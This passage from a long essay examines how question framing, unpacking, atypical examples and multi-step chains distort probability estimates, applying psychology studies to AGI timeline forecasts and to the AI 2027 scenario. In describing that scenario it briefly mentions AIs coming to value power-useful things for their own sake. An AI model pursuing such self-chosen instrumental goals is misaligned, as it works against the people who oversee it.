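Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, since each physician concentrated on one period and gave too little weight to the rest. Forgetting can't explain it, because no physician needs a reminder that a patient might live for more than ten years. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. The most distant period got the highest probability, which suggests that people are willing to give probability to a remote period when asked about it specifically.

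The researchers then gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts when there are only two options.

The rule for two options has exceptions. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz asked some people how probable it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others how probable the reverse was. The two average answers summed to less than 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% and extended the theory to allow for them. If AGI is as unfamiliar to respondents as the freezing point of gasoline, "Will AGI arrive by 2060?" and "Will 2060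 pass without AGI?" could both get low estimates.

Numerical scales may also make people's judgments more balanced. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (Windschitl, 2000) argues that answering on a scale from 0 to 100 makes a person divide it between two hypotheses, which draws attention to the alternative. Someone who only says that AGI is "likely" to arrive soon does not have to divide anything.

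Unpacking can change decisions as well as probability estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a CAT scan of the head for a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. For half of the students, the case description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses. For the others, it also named four conditions more serious than sinusitis. The symptoms were the same, but 20% of the first group would order the scan, compared with 32% of the second.

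### Missing branches and the rest of the world

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one of why a car might fail to start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of people imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches.

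The cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems". For example, if people who saw the full tree put 40 cases in those three branches, people who saw the shorter tree should have put 40 more in "all other problems". The increase was far smaller than it should have been. Experienced mechanics did better than other people, but even their figure rose only about half as much as it should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two branches.

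Failing to think of the missing causes is only one possible explanation for this error. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tested three. Missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so put some of the missing causes under the branches they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Only availability is about imagination. An expert may, for example, give "later or never" a low probability because they trust the survey's designers, who seem to consider it minor.

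Search-and-rescue planners routinely assign a probability to a residual. When someone goes missing in a forest, planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments and give a probability to each segment and to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. Hill (2012) writes in *Cognition in the woods* that searches most often take too long because the person had left the area and the planners were slow to extend it.

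Hill showed 32 experienced planners a map and told them about a missing deer hunter. They first gave one probability that the hunter was inside the search area and another that he had left it. Half then judged five possible exit routes one at a time, while the other half judged five segments of the area. Everyone then gave the two overall probabilities again.

The planners who considered the exit routes had first given 19% to the rest of the world. Their probabilities for the five routes summed to 72% on average, nearly four times as much. But when they judged the rest of the world as a whole again, they gave it only 22%. Among the planners who considered segments of the search area, the probability for the rest of the world fell from 16% to 14%. In both groups, considering one side in detail raised its overall probability by two or three points.

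Hill points out that a starting probability that is too low also distorts later estimates. Each time searchers check a segment and find nobody, the probability of every other place, including the rest of the world, rises by Bayes' theorem. If the rest of the world starts too low, many searches must fail before its probability is high enough for planners to act on. The same arithmetic applies to years without AGI. In the worked example, if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2035, a forecaster who had given 22% to "after 2060 or never" should now give 40%, and one who had given 30% should give 50%, so the difference between them grows from eight points to ten.

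### Bookmakers and the value of expertise

Bookmakers lose money if their odds are wrong, so they have a reason to judge probabilities accurately. Odds of three to one against a team imply a 25% chance that it wins. Ayton (1997), in *How to Be Incoherent and Seductive*, compared British bookmakers' odds for general football results, such as a win for one team, with their odds for the exact scores that would produce each result. The implied probability of the general result was smaller than the sum of the probabilities for the exact scores, and the gap grew with the number of scores.

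Ayton also found that the sum of bookmakers' implied probabilities increased with the number of horses in a race. Under the 1994 theory, the sum should not increase, because bookmakers list every horse by name and so leave nothing to unpack. The 1997 revision can accommodate this finding because it allows separate judgments of listed items to sum to more than a judgment of the whole list.

According to *How bookies make your money*, betting markets are a good place to look for biases in probability judgment because the events and the stakes are real. But the odds are also prices, so the implied probabilities for a complete set of outcomes normally sum to more than 100%, and the excess is the bookmaker's profit margin. Margins are higher on complicated bets, such as which of more than twenty players will score first. Ayton's results may therefore show what customers will pay for a detailed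 bet rather than what bookmakers believe.

Across these studies, expertise helped a little at most. The mechanics noticed more of what was missing than other people did, but not all of it. The Tel Aviv specialists gave probabilities that summed to 164%. Half of Hill's more experienced planners raised their estimate for the side they had examined, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced ones. This comparison involves very few people, but it provides no evidence that experience reduces the effect.

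Mechanics, doctors and rescue planners see many cases and usually learn how each one ended. AGI forecasters have never seen a case end, so they have had less chance to learn how much probability belongs in the residual category.

### Is the list or the whole nearer the truth?

Subadditivity shows that people's estimates are inconsistent, but not which estimate is wrong. The 19% that Hill's planners first gave to the rest of the world may have been too low, but the 72% they gave to the exit routes was not necessarily better. The planners who judged segments of the search area gave them a total of 107%, which is more than a probability can be.

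Random error alone could produce such totals. A 2012 article in *Psychological Bulletin* proposed that subadditivity arises from noise in the way people turn evidence into estimates. Suppose the right answer is 5%. A careless person might guess 15 points too high, but nobody can guess more than 5 points too low. Errors on small probabilities therefore tend to push the average up, and the more small parts a question is split into, the more these errors inflate the total. If this is the main cause, splitting "later or never" into ten scenarios would make the total too high, and the original estimate might have been about right.

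Redelmeier and colleagues compared their results with outcome frequencies in the medical literature, and all four groups of Tel Aviv physicians gave probabilities higher than those frequencies. People overestimated whatever the question spelled out and underestimated everything else. For AGI, this supports the worry that forecasters give too little probability to a residual option such as "later or never", but it also suggests that a forecaster asked only about "AGI after 2100" would overestimate its probability.

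*Support Theory* reports that subadditivity was weaker when people estimated frequencies than when they estimated probabilities, so asking forecasters for frequencies might reduce the error. A doctor can think of 100 similar patients, but it is less clear what 100 cases of AGI would be. The error can also persist when people estimate frequencies, as it did in the fault-tree experiment, which asked about 100 cars.

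### Late arrival as a residual

Unpacking provides the strongest argument for the claim about late arrival. The original argument works only if forecasters try to construct a late scenario, find it difficult and lower their estimate for that reason (premises 2 and 3). The argument from unpacking requires only that people assign too little probability to a residual category and that late arrival usually falls in one. The evidence for it is also better, since several of the experiments tested professionals and most measured the effect in percentages.

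Both surveys group late outcomes together. ESPAI's fixed-years questions usually stop at 50 years, so the probability a respondent gives to later dates appears only as the difference between the last answer and 100%. The 20% that LEAP's experts left for "2100 or later, or never" covers permanent treaties, wars that end advanced research, a technical barrier nobody overcomes, and a century of slow progress that succeeds in 2130. It also covers a world in which AGI exists but most of LEAP's panelists never agree that it does.

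Support theory predicts that if experts give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, they will give a 20% chance of no AGI by then, so the two answers sum to 100%. The answers would still sum to 100% if every expert had overlooked half of the reasons for a long delay, so asking LEAP's question the other way round would not reveal the error. To find it, researchers have to unpack the 20% into specific reasons for a delay.

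Two results give a rough idea of how much unpacking could change LEAP's 20%. In support theory, unpacking changes the ratio between the support for the residual and the support for everything else. For the Stanford doctors, this ratio rose from 50:50 to 69:31, a factor of about 2.2, which would raise LEAP's 20% to about 36%. For Hill's planners, the final estimate rose only from 19% to 22%, raising the ratio by a factor of about 1.2, which would raise LEAP's figure to 23%. Neither doctors nor rescue planners are a close match for AI experts, and the two results are too far apart to justify any particular correction.

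### Early arrival is packed too

"AGI by 2035" is also a general description that covers several routes. Companies might build AGI by enlarging today's models or by finding a better way to train them. AI systems might take over most AI research and speed it up. A small laboratory might have an idea that everyone else missed, or a government might run a secret project. Listing these routes in a question should raise people's probability estimates for early arrival, just as listing treaties and wars raises their estimates for late arrival.

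To see this in the worked example, suppose that listing the routes to AGI by 2035 raises their support from 40 to 50, just as splitting "after 2060 or never" raised its support from 20 to 30.

| What the question spells out | By 2035 | 2036 to 2060 | After 2060 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither end | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Late outcomes only | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Early routes only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
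| Both ends | 45% | 27% | 27% |

The same forecaster, with the same knowledge, gives between 20% and 30% to "after 2060 or never". Spelling out both the early and late outcomes raises their probabilities and lowers that of the middle range, which is still packed. The late outcomes gain more in that case, but only because the example adds ten points of support to each end and the late outcomes started with less.

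Unpacking can therefore shift estimates toward either earlier or later dates, depending on which possibilities are spelled out. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. A question that lists six kinds of delay beside a bare "AGI by 2035" goes against that advice as much as one that lists six routes to AGI by 2035 beside a bare "later or never". Hill warns of the same danger in searches for lost people. Planners who dwell on how a person might have left the area could abandon it too soon, even though searchers often walk past a person on the first attempt.

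When a question doesn't list scenarios for either side, forecasters unpack it themselves. An engineer at an AI company may be able to name five routes to AGI by 2035 but group every kind of delay under "something goes wrong". A historian of technology may be able to list many promising inventions that stalled but have only one vague idea of how AGI could come soon. The two would have unpacked opposite sides of the same question.

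## When listing unusual cases lowers the estimate

People judge death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. This contradicts support theory, which holds that listing examples can raise an estimate or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The effect is a form of superadditivity, in which people judge a whole to be more probable than its parts taken together. If it also occurs in timeline forecasts, a survey that lists unusual reasons for delay could produce a lower probability of late AGI than a survey that lists none.

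### Typical and atypical examples

The disease list comes from *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* by Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004). They compared plain descriptions of events with descriptions that added a few examples and a catch-all. In one problem, people judged the probability that a businessman does business with "a European country" or, in the other version, with "England, France, or some other European country". Typical examples like these didn't change the estimates, but atypical ones lowered them.

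An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers suggests how large the effect is. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 British and American students short problems, including one about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah "hates some types of pets". Others got a question that named either tarantulas, a typical pet for a child to hate, or horses, an atypical one, followed by "or some other types of pets". Two more groups got the plain question after spending a minute memorising a list of words that included one of these examples.

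| Where the example appeared | Typical example | Atypical example |
|---|---|---|
| In the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| In the word list | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Nowhere (plain question) | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Naming an atypical example in the question lowered the average estimate by almost twelve points. Having the same example fresh in memory had no effect, so the example lowers estimates only when it is part of what people are judging. An AI researcher who has just read about a possible war should be less affected than one whose survey question names war as a cause of delay. These averages cover only seven problems, and the size of the drop may depend heavily on the choice of problems.

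### Why a weak example crowds out stronger ones

Sloman and colleagues argue that people interpret a category narrowly. When people hear "a disease", they think of a few typical causes of death, such as cancer and heart attacks, and base their estimate on those. When a question names cirrhosis, they think about cirrhosis instead of cancer. Since cirrhosis kills fewer people, their estimate falls.

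On this account, an example's effect depends on how typical and how strong it is. A typical example changes the estimate little because people would have thought of it anyway. An atypical example lowers the estimate if it is weaker than the examples it replaces and raises it if it is stronger. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report in their work on diverse examples that the 2004 experiments confirmed both the fall and the rise.

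The same pattern appears when people estimate how long a task will take, which is closer to a timeline. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 Italian students how many minutes they would need to format the same dictionary entry. The average was 8.5 minutes when the question named no steps, 6.2 when it mentioned adding italics and boldface, and 12.7 when it mentioned inserting phonetic symbols. After the researchers adjusted for computer skills, mentioning the quick steps clearly lowered estimates, but the increase from mentioning the slow ones was less certain.

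In another of their experiments, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date. Their estimates averaged 74 minutes when the question mentioned a step at the start, taking off their jogging clothes, and 49 minutes when it mentioned a step at the end, putting on the clothes they had chosen. A follow-up experiment suggested that people picture a task more fully when they start from its beginning. If the same effect applies to AGI forecasts, a question that mentions final testing before release might produce earlier dates than one that mentions the search for a new method.

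Lists can also lower estimates when no example is weak. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which adding detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. For example, people judge rolling "a 2, 4 or 6" on a die less likely than rolling "an even number". Crowding out can't explain this, because people already know which numbers are even, and 2, 4 and 6 are equally good examples. Redden and Frederick argue that the longer description is harder to process and that people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely, which resembles Schwarz's argument that difficulty serves as information. Processing difficulty doesn't explain the formatting experiment, though, since italics are no harder to read about than phonetic symbols.

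People who know very little can give superadditive estimates even without a list, as Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found when they asked about the freezing points of alcohol and gasoline. A plausible reason is that people looked for evidence for the claim they were asked about, found hardly any and gave a low number, without noticing that they also lacked evidence for the opposite claim.

### One process that produces both effects

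Listing typical cases and listing atypical ones could have opposite effects on an estimate even if people think about both in the same way. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) propose in *Where do hypotheses come from?* that people estimate a probability by considering possibilities one after another, much like Markov chain Monte Carlo, a widely used class of computer algorithms. The process has four steps.

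1. The question sets the starting point. If it names examples, people start from those. If it names none, they start from whatever comes to mind, which is usually something fairly likely.
2. They think of another possibility, often one similar to the last.
3. They compare the two. If the new one is more probable, they move to it. If it is less probable, they move to it only some of the time, with a probability equal to the ratio between the two. When they don't move, they count the old possibility again.
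4. After a limited number of rounds they stop. Their estimate is the share of rounds they spent on possibilities that fit the question.

People following this procedure only need to judge how probable one possibility is relative to another. They would reach the right answer from any starting point if they had unlimited rounds, but with few rounds, the starting point affects their answer.

Suppose a forecaster can think of six scenarios. AGI arrives after 2075 in two of them, either because research slows or because of a world war, and by 2075 in the other four. "Research slows" has a weight of 4, "world war" has a weight of 1, and the four earlier scenarios have a weight of 2 each, so late arrival has 5 of the 13 units of weight, or 38%. In each round, the forecaster thinks of one of the other five scenarios at random.

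A forecaster who starts from "research slows" moves to an earlier scenario only half the time when one comes up, because each earlier scenario is half as probable as "research slows". A forecaster who starts from "world war" always moves, because every other scenario is more probable. After one step, the chance of being on a late scenario is 60% from "research slows" and 20% from "world war". The table shows the average estimates of late arrival, assuming that people who are asked without examples start from one of the two late scenarios, chosen in proportion to its weight.

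| The question names | After 5 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Research slows" | 57% | 40% |
| No example | 55% | 40% |
| "World war" | 46% | 39% |

The forecaster follows the same rule throughout, but the typical example raises the estimate a little and the atypical one lowers it a lot. All three estimates start too high because the question itself leads the forecaster to think of a late scenario. The atypical example happens to bring the answer closest to 38%, so a list that lowers an estimate doesn't necessarily make it less accurate.

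Dasgupta and colleagues tested the account by telling 59 people about one object in a scene, such as a table, and asking how likely it was that the scene also contained an object beginning with a certain letter. For the letter C, some questions gave typical examples (a chair, a computer and a curtain), while others gave atypical ones (a cannon, a cow and a canoe). Compared with questions that gave no examples, estimates were higher with typical examples and lower with atypical ones.

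A second experiment, with 180 people, used the same examples with different scenes. A crosswalk, for example, is typical beside a road but not beside a sink. Atypical examples again lowered estimates, and which examples had this effect depended on the scene. Typical examples made no clear difference this time. This suggests that an unusual cause of AGI delay can become a typical one when the news changes. In a year of serious treaty negotiations, a ban on large training runs might come to mind as readily as a slowdown in research.

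The account also predicts larger effects in both directions for people who have less time or something else to remember, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among people given five seconds to answer, the faster responses showed a larger rise from typical examples but no larger fall from atypical ones. Among people who had to remember three digits while answering, the fall was larger than in the original experiment but the rise was not. The account also assumes that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 100%, which was not true of the answers about alcohol and gasoline.

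Sloman and colleagues may have found no overall rise from typical examples because their participants had no deadline, whereas those in the guessing game had twenty seconds. In Dasgupta and colleagues' simulations, the rise from typical examples fades after fewer rounds than the fall from unusual ones. A survey whose respondents think for a long time, as LEAP's do, might therefore show only the fall.

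### Unpacking "AGI arrives after 2075"

An experiment on AGI could put one of three questions to each expert, and ask for a single probability.

- How likely is it that AGI arrives after 2075, as opposed to by then?
- How likely is it that AGI arrives after 2075 because research slows, hardware stops improving, key abilities prove hard to build, or for any other reason, as opposed to by then?
- How likely is it that AGI arrives after 2075 because of a world war, a lasting ban, a collapse of the chip supply, or for any other reason, as opposed to by then?

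All three questions are about the same event. Without the closing phrase, experts might think the third question is only about catastrophes. There is no known experiment of this kind on AGI dates, so the following table contains predictions, each relative to the plain question.

| Account | Typical causes | Atypical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Support theory | Same or higher | Same or higher |
| Narrow interpretation | Same | Lower if the causes seem weak, higher if they seem strong |
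| Difficulty of processing | Lower if experts already have the causes in mind | Unclear, because the list also reminds people of causes they had missed |
| Sampling | Higher, mainly in quick answers | Lower if the causes seem improbable |

The prediction for atypical causes depends on what makes a cause strong. A world war might be almost certain to delay AGI if it happened, but it adds little to the probability of late arrival if it is unlikely to happen. The disease example suggests that how much a cause adds to the probability matters more than how severe its effect would be, since cirrhosis is a serious illness but causes a small share of deaths. An expert who thinks a war over the chip factories is likely should therefore give a higher estimate on the third question, and one who thinks it far-fetched should give a lower one. The average could then stay the same while the two experts'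 estimates move further apart.

The fall in the pets experiment amounts to multiplying the odds by about 0.63. If the effect were the same size for AGI forecasts, an expert who would give 30% to arrival after 2075 when asked the plain question would give about 21% when asked the third. Students judging a child's feelings about animals are a poor guide to AI researchers, so the figure shows only that the effect could be large enough to matter.

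The variety of causes in a list may also matter. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people gave higher estimates for lists of diverse examples than for lists of similar ones. For example, they thought a businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Both lists of causes for late AGI are fairly uniform, one technical and the other political. People might give a higher estimate for a list that combined a research slowdown, a ban and a chip shortage than for either of those lists.

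### Late arrival and unusual arrival

The claim about imagination groups late and unusual arrivals together, but a list of scenarios can affect their estimated probabilities differently. Listing ordinary obstacles should raise the estimated probability of late arrival or leave it unchanged, while listing exotic ones may lower it, even if people then take those obstacles more seriously. For example, an expert who spends the time thinking about bans might raise the probability of a lasting ban from 1% to 3% but forget about slow research, and so give a lower total probability of late arrival.

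Evidence can also lower an estimate that it should raise. Dasgupta and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which people judged an outcome less probable after hearing evidence in favour of one of its weaker causes. For example, news that two governments have begun talks on an AI treaty should slightly raise forecasters' estimates of the probability that AGI arrives late. But forecasters could lower their estimates if they focus on the treaty, decide that it will probably fail and neglect the other reasons for delay.

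If a question illustrates "AGI by 2035" with a lone inventor and a secret government project, experts may also give early arrival too little probability because they think less about large companies. In other experiments, however, people became more confident in a possibility when the question set it beside implausible alternatives. A survey that asks for the probability of AGI by 2075, "as opposed to a delay caused by a world war or a lasting ban", might therefore make arrival by then seem more probable.

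The effect of listing unusual cases depends heavily on whether people give one number for the whole list or a number for each item. Most of the large effects of unpacking, such as the 164% total from the Tel Aviv physicians, came from separate judgments. An expert who has to give separate probabilities for a war, a ban, a chip shortage and "any other reason" can't ignore slow research entirely, because it falls under the last item, which needs its own number. But the total of the separate numbers may then be too high.

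Asking forecasters to come up with their own unusual routes, as some scenario exercises do, could also backfire. People give lower probabilities to possibilities they thought of themselves than other people give to the same possibilities when presented with them. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people who search for possibilities also think of many alternatives. A forecaster who spends an hour inventing reasons for a century of delay will probably also think of several ways around each one.

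## Detailed stories and long chains of conditions

The lists of causes discussed so far ended with a phrase such as "or any other reason", so they covered the same outcomes as the plain description. A scenario usually has no such phrase. "AGI arrives in 2028 because companies automate their own research" leaves out every other way for AGI to arrive in 2028, so it can't be more probable than "AGI arrives in 2028". It may still sound more probable because it includes a reason.

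### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is the probability of B if A happens. No probability exceeds 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. This is the conjunction rule, and people who judge the pair more probable than one of its members commit the conjunction fallacy. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* illustrates the rule with two predictions from Joe Biden's presidency: that Kamala Harris would become the next president, and that Biden would be removed from office and Harris would become president. Removal was only one way for Harris to reach the presidency, so the longer prediction could not be the likelier one.

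Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a 1982 conference in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Some of the forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and they gave 0.14% on average. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and they gave 0.47%, more than three times as much.

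An invasion is an obvious reason for a break in relations, but forecasters who were asked only about the break had to think of a reason themselves. Each forecaster saw one version, so only the two groups' averages broke the rule. The result goes beyond the unpacking experiments, because naming one cause raised the estimate even though the question excluded all the others. The size of the effect is hard to apply to AGI forecasts because both averages were below 1%, and an estimate as high as 40% can't triple.

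Some AI forecasters tell a story with many steps, which may make its ending seem more likely. Others estimate a probability for each step and multiply these probabilities together, which can make the same ending seem almost impossible.

### One early path, told month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. In it, AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful systems continues and one in which it slows down.

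The obvious objection is that so much detail makes an early date seem more probable than it is. Suppose a scenario makes twenty claims, each with an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all twenty are true is about 1%. A reader who has followed events month by month may still give AGI in 2027 a higher probability than before, much as Carroll's students thought Carter more likely to win after imagining his victory. There is no equally famous month-by-month story about AGI arriving in 2085 to offset this effect.

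However, the 1% is the probability of the whole story, and AGI could arrive in 2027 even if most of the details are wrong. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepts that the details are improbable. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he gives the AIs' goals as an example. In the story, the AIs come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. The authors gave this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, but Lifland points out that any other specific goal would be unlikely too.

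Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a scenario because they considered most claims about the future too vague. They made theirs as concrete and quantitative as they could, "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures", and planned to offer prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also say their goal is predictive accuracy, so they can't defend the story as a mere illustration.

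Detail does make a forecast easier to check than a bare claim that AGI might come soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

The story may affect readers in ways its authors didn't intend, but there is little evidence on this. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles that wrongly implied the authors had been confident of a 2027 date. 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. The articles show that readers can mistake a story for a firm prediction, but not that anyone's own probability of early AGI went up.

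Writing a story forwards can also lead to a date that is too early. Suppose a story has five stages, and each has a 50% chance of taking six months, a 30% chance of taking a year and a 20% chance of taking two years. A writer who chooses the most likely duration for each stage reaches the end in two and a half years. Each choice is reasonable, but together they leave out all the delays. The average time to the end is 4.75 years, and the chance that every stage takes only six months is about 3%.

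Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, then discarded the result and started over. But they also drew on trend extrapolations and war games, and the AI Futures Project defines the mode as the most likely year for the milestone itself, not as the sum of the most likely stages. The bias is therefore more a reason for caution about scenarios in general than proof of an error in this one.

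### How the authors' dates moved

If telling a vivid story fixed a date in the writers' minds, their forecasts should have stayed near 2027. The table gives the median AGI dates for two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, as the AI Futures Project records them. AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April.

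| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

While the team was writing, Lifland's median moved seven years earlier, as the objection would predict, but Kokotajlo's moved a year later. Lifland attributes his change partly to strong results on a test of AI research skills and to early versions of the team's forecasting model. Time spent around people who expected AGI sooner was probably another reason. With only two people and no comparison group, it is impossible to separate the effect of writing the story from the other influences.

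After publication, both medians moved later, Kokotajlo's because he thought events were running somewhat slower than the scenario, and Lifland's because of corrections and then a new version of the model. In early 2026 the medians moved earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete, as METR measures it, was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and so lowered his estimate of the task length an AI would need to master before it could replace a company's programmers.

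In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They published full date ranges for the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
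| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland helped to write the best-known story of early AGI, yet he gave a 10% chance that even automated coding would take until after October 2070. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the long tail doesn't come from treaties or other deliberate delays. Evidently a person can describe one early path in great detail and still assign a large probability to late arrival. Kokotajlo, with the same evidence and the same story, gave only a 10% chance to any date after April 2030.

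The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

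After METR's estimate, they all expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

The team supported the new dates mainly with extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' research judgment gave the second half of 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its larger model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These calculations don't require a story, but Koehler's account of confidence suggests that people who have spent years treating one path as true may be quicker to accept evidence that fits it. That could have contributed to the team's return to 2027. However, the team had moved to later dates more than once in 2025, which is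 evidence against the story having fixed its views.

### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Detail can also support a much lower probability of early arrival. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions.

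Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. An AI that matched every human expert but cost thousands of dollars an hour would not qualify. They divided the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming the steps it depends on had succeeded.

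| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
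| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The cost estimate lowers the total more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their estimate of how much computation an AGI needs on the human brain, and allow for the true amount to be up to ten thousand times larger or smaller. They estimate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within fifteen years. AGI would then be cheap enough only if it needed far less computation than a brain.

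In the last five estimates, an event counts only if it pushes AGI beyond 2043. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a severe depression about a 10% chance of happening in twenty years and a 50% chance of causing such a delay if it does. That makes a 5% chance of a delay from depression and a 95% chance of avoiding one. All five derailment estimates multiply to about 38%, while the first five steps multiply to about 1.1%. On these numbers, AGI by 2043 would be very unlikely even without any derailments.

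A long chain gives a low total even when every step seems fairly likely.

| Probability of each of ten steps | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Multiplying the essay's ten estimates gives the same result as multiplying ten probabilities of about 58%. For the product to reach even 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, each step would need a probability of about 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they ask whether it is fair.

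### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such calculations usually go wrong, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) explains, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

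One surprising outcome doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The criticism is that a candidate who has already survived five stages has shown unexpected strength, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%. If the six probabilities had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the overall chance would have been 14%. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a forecaster who looks hard enough can break almost any proposition, including one that turned out to be true, into enough stages to make it seem unlikely.

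**Correlated steps.** A single hidden factor can make many steps succeed or fail together. For example, AI research might be equally likely to be easy or hard, with each of ten steps having a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. A forecaster who looks at any one step on its own will correctly give it 60%, but multiplying ten such estimates gives 0.6%. The correct answer is about 17%, because half the time research is easy and all ten steps then have a 35% chance of succeeding. The right numbers to multiply are the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. These rise from 60% for the first step to 75% for the second and 84% for the third, because each success makes it more likely that research is easy.

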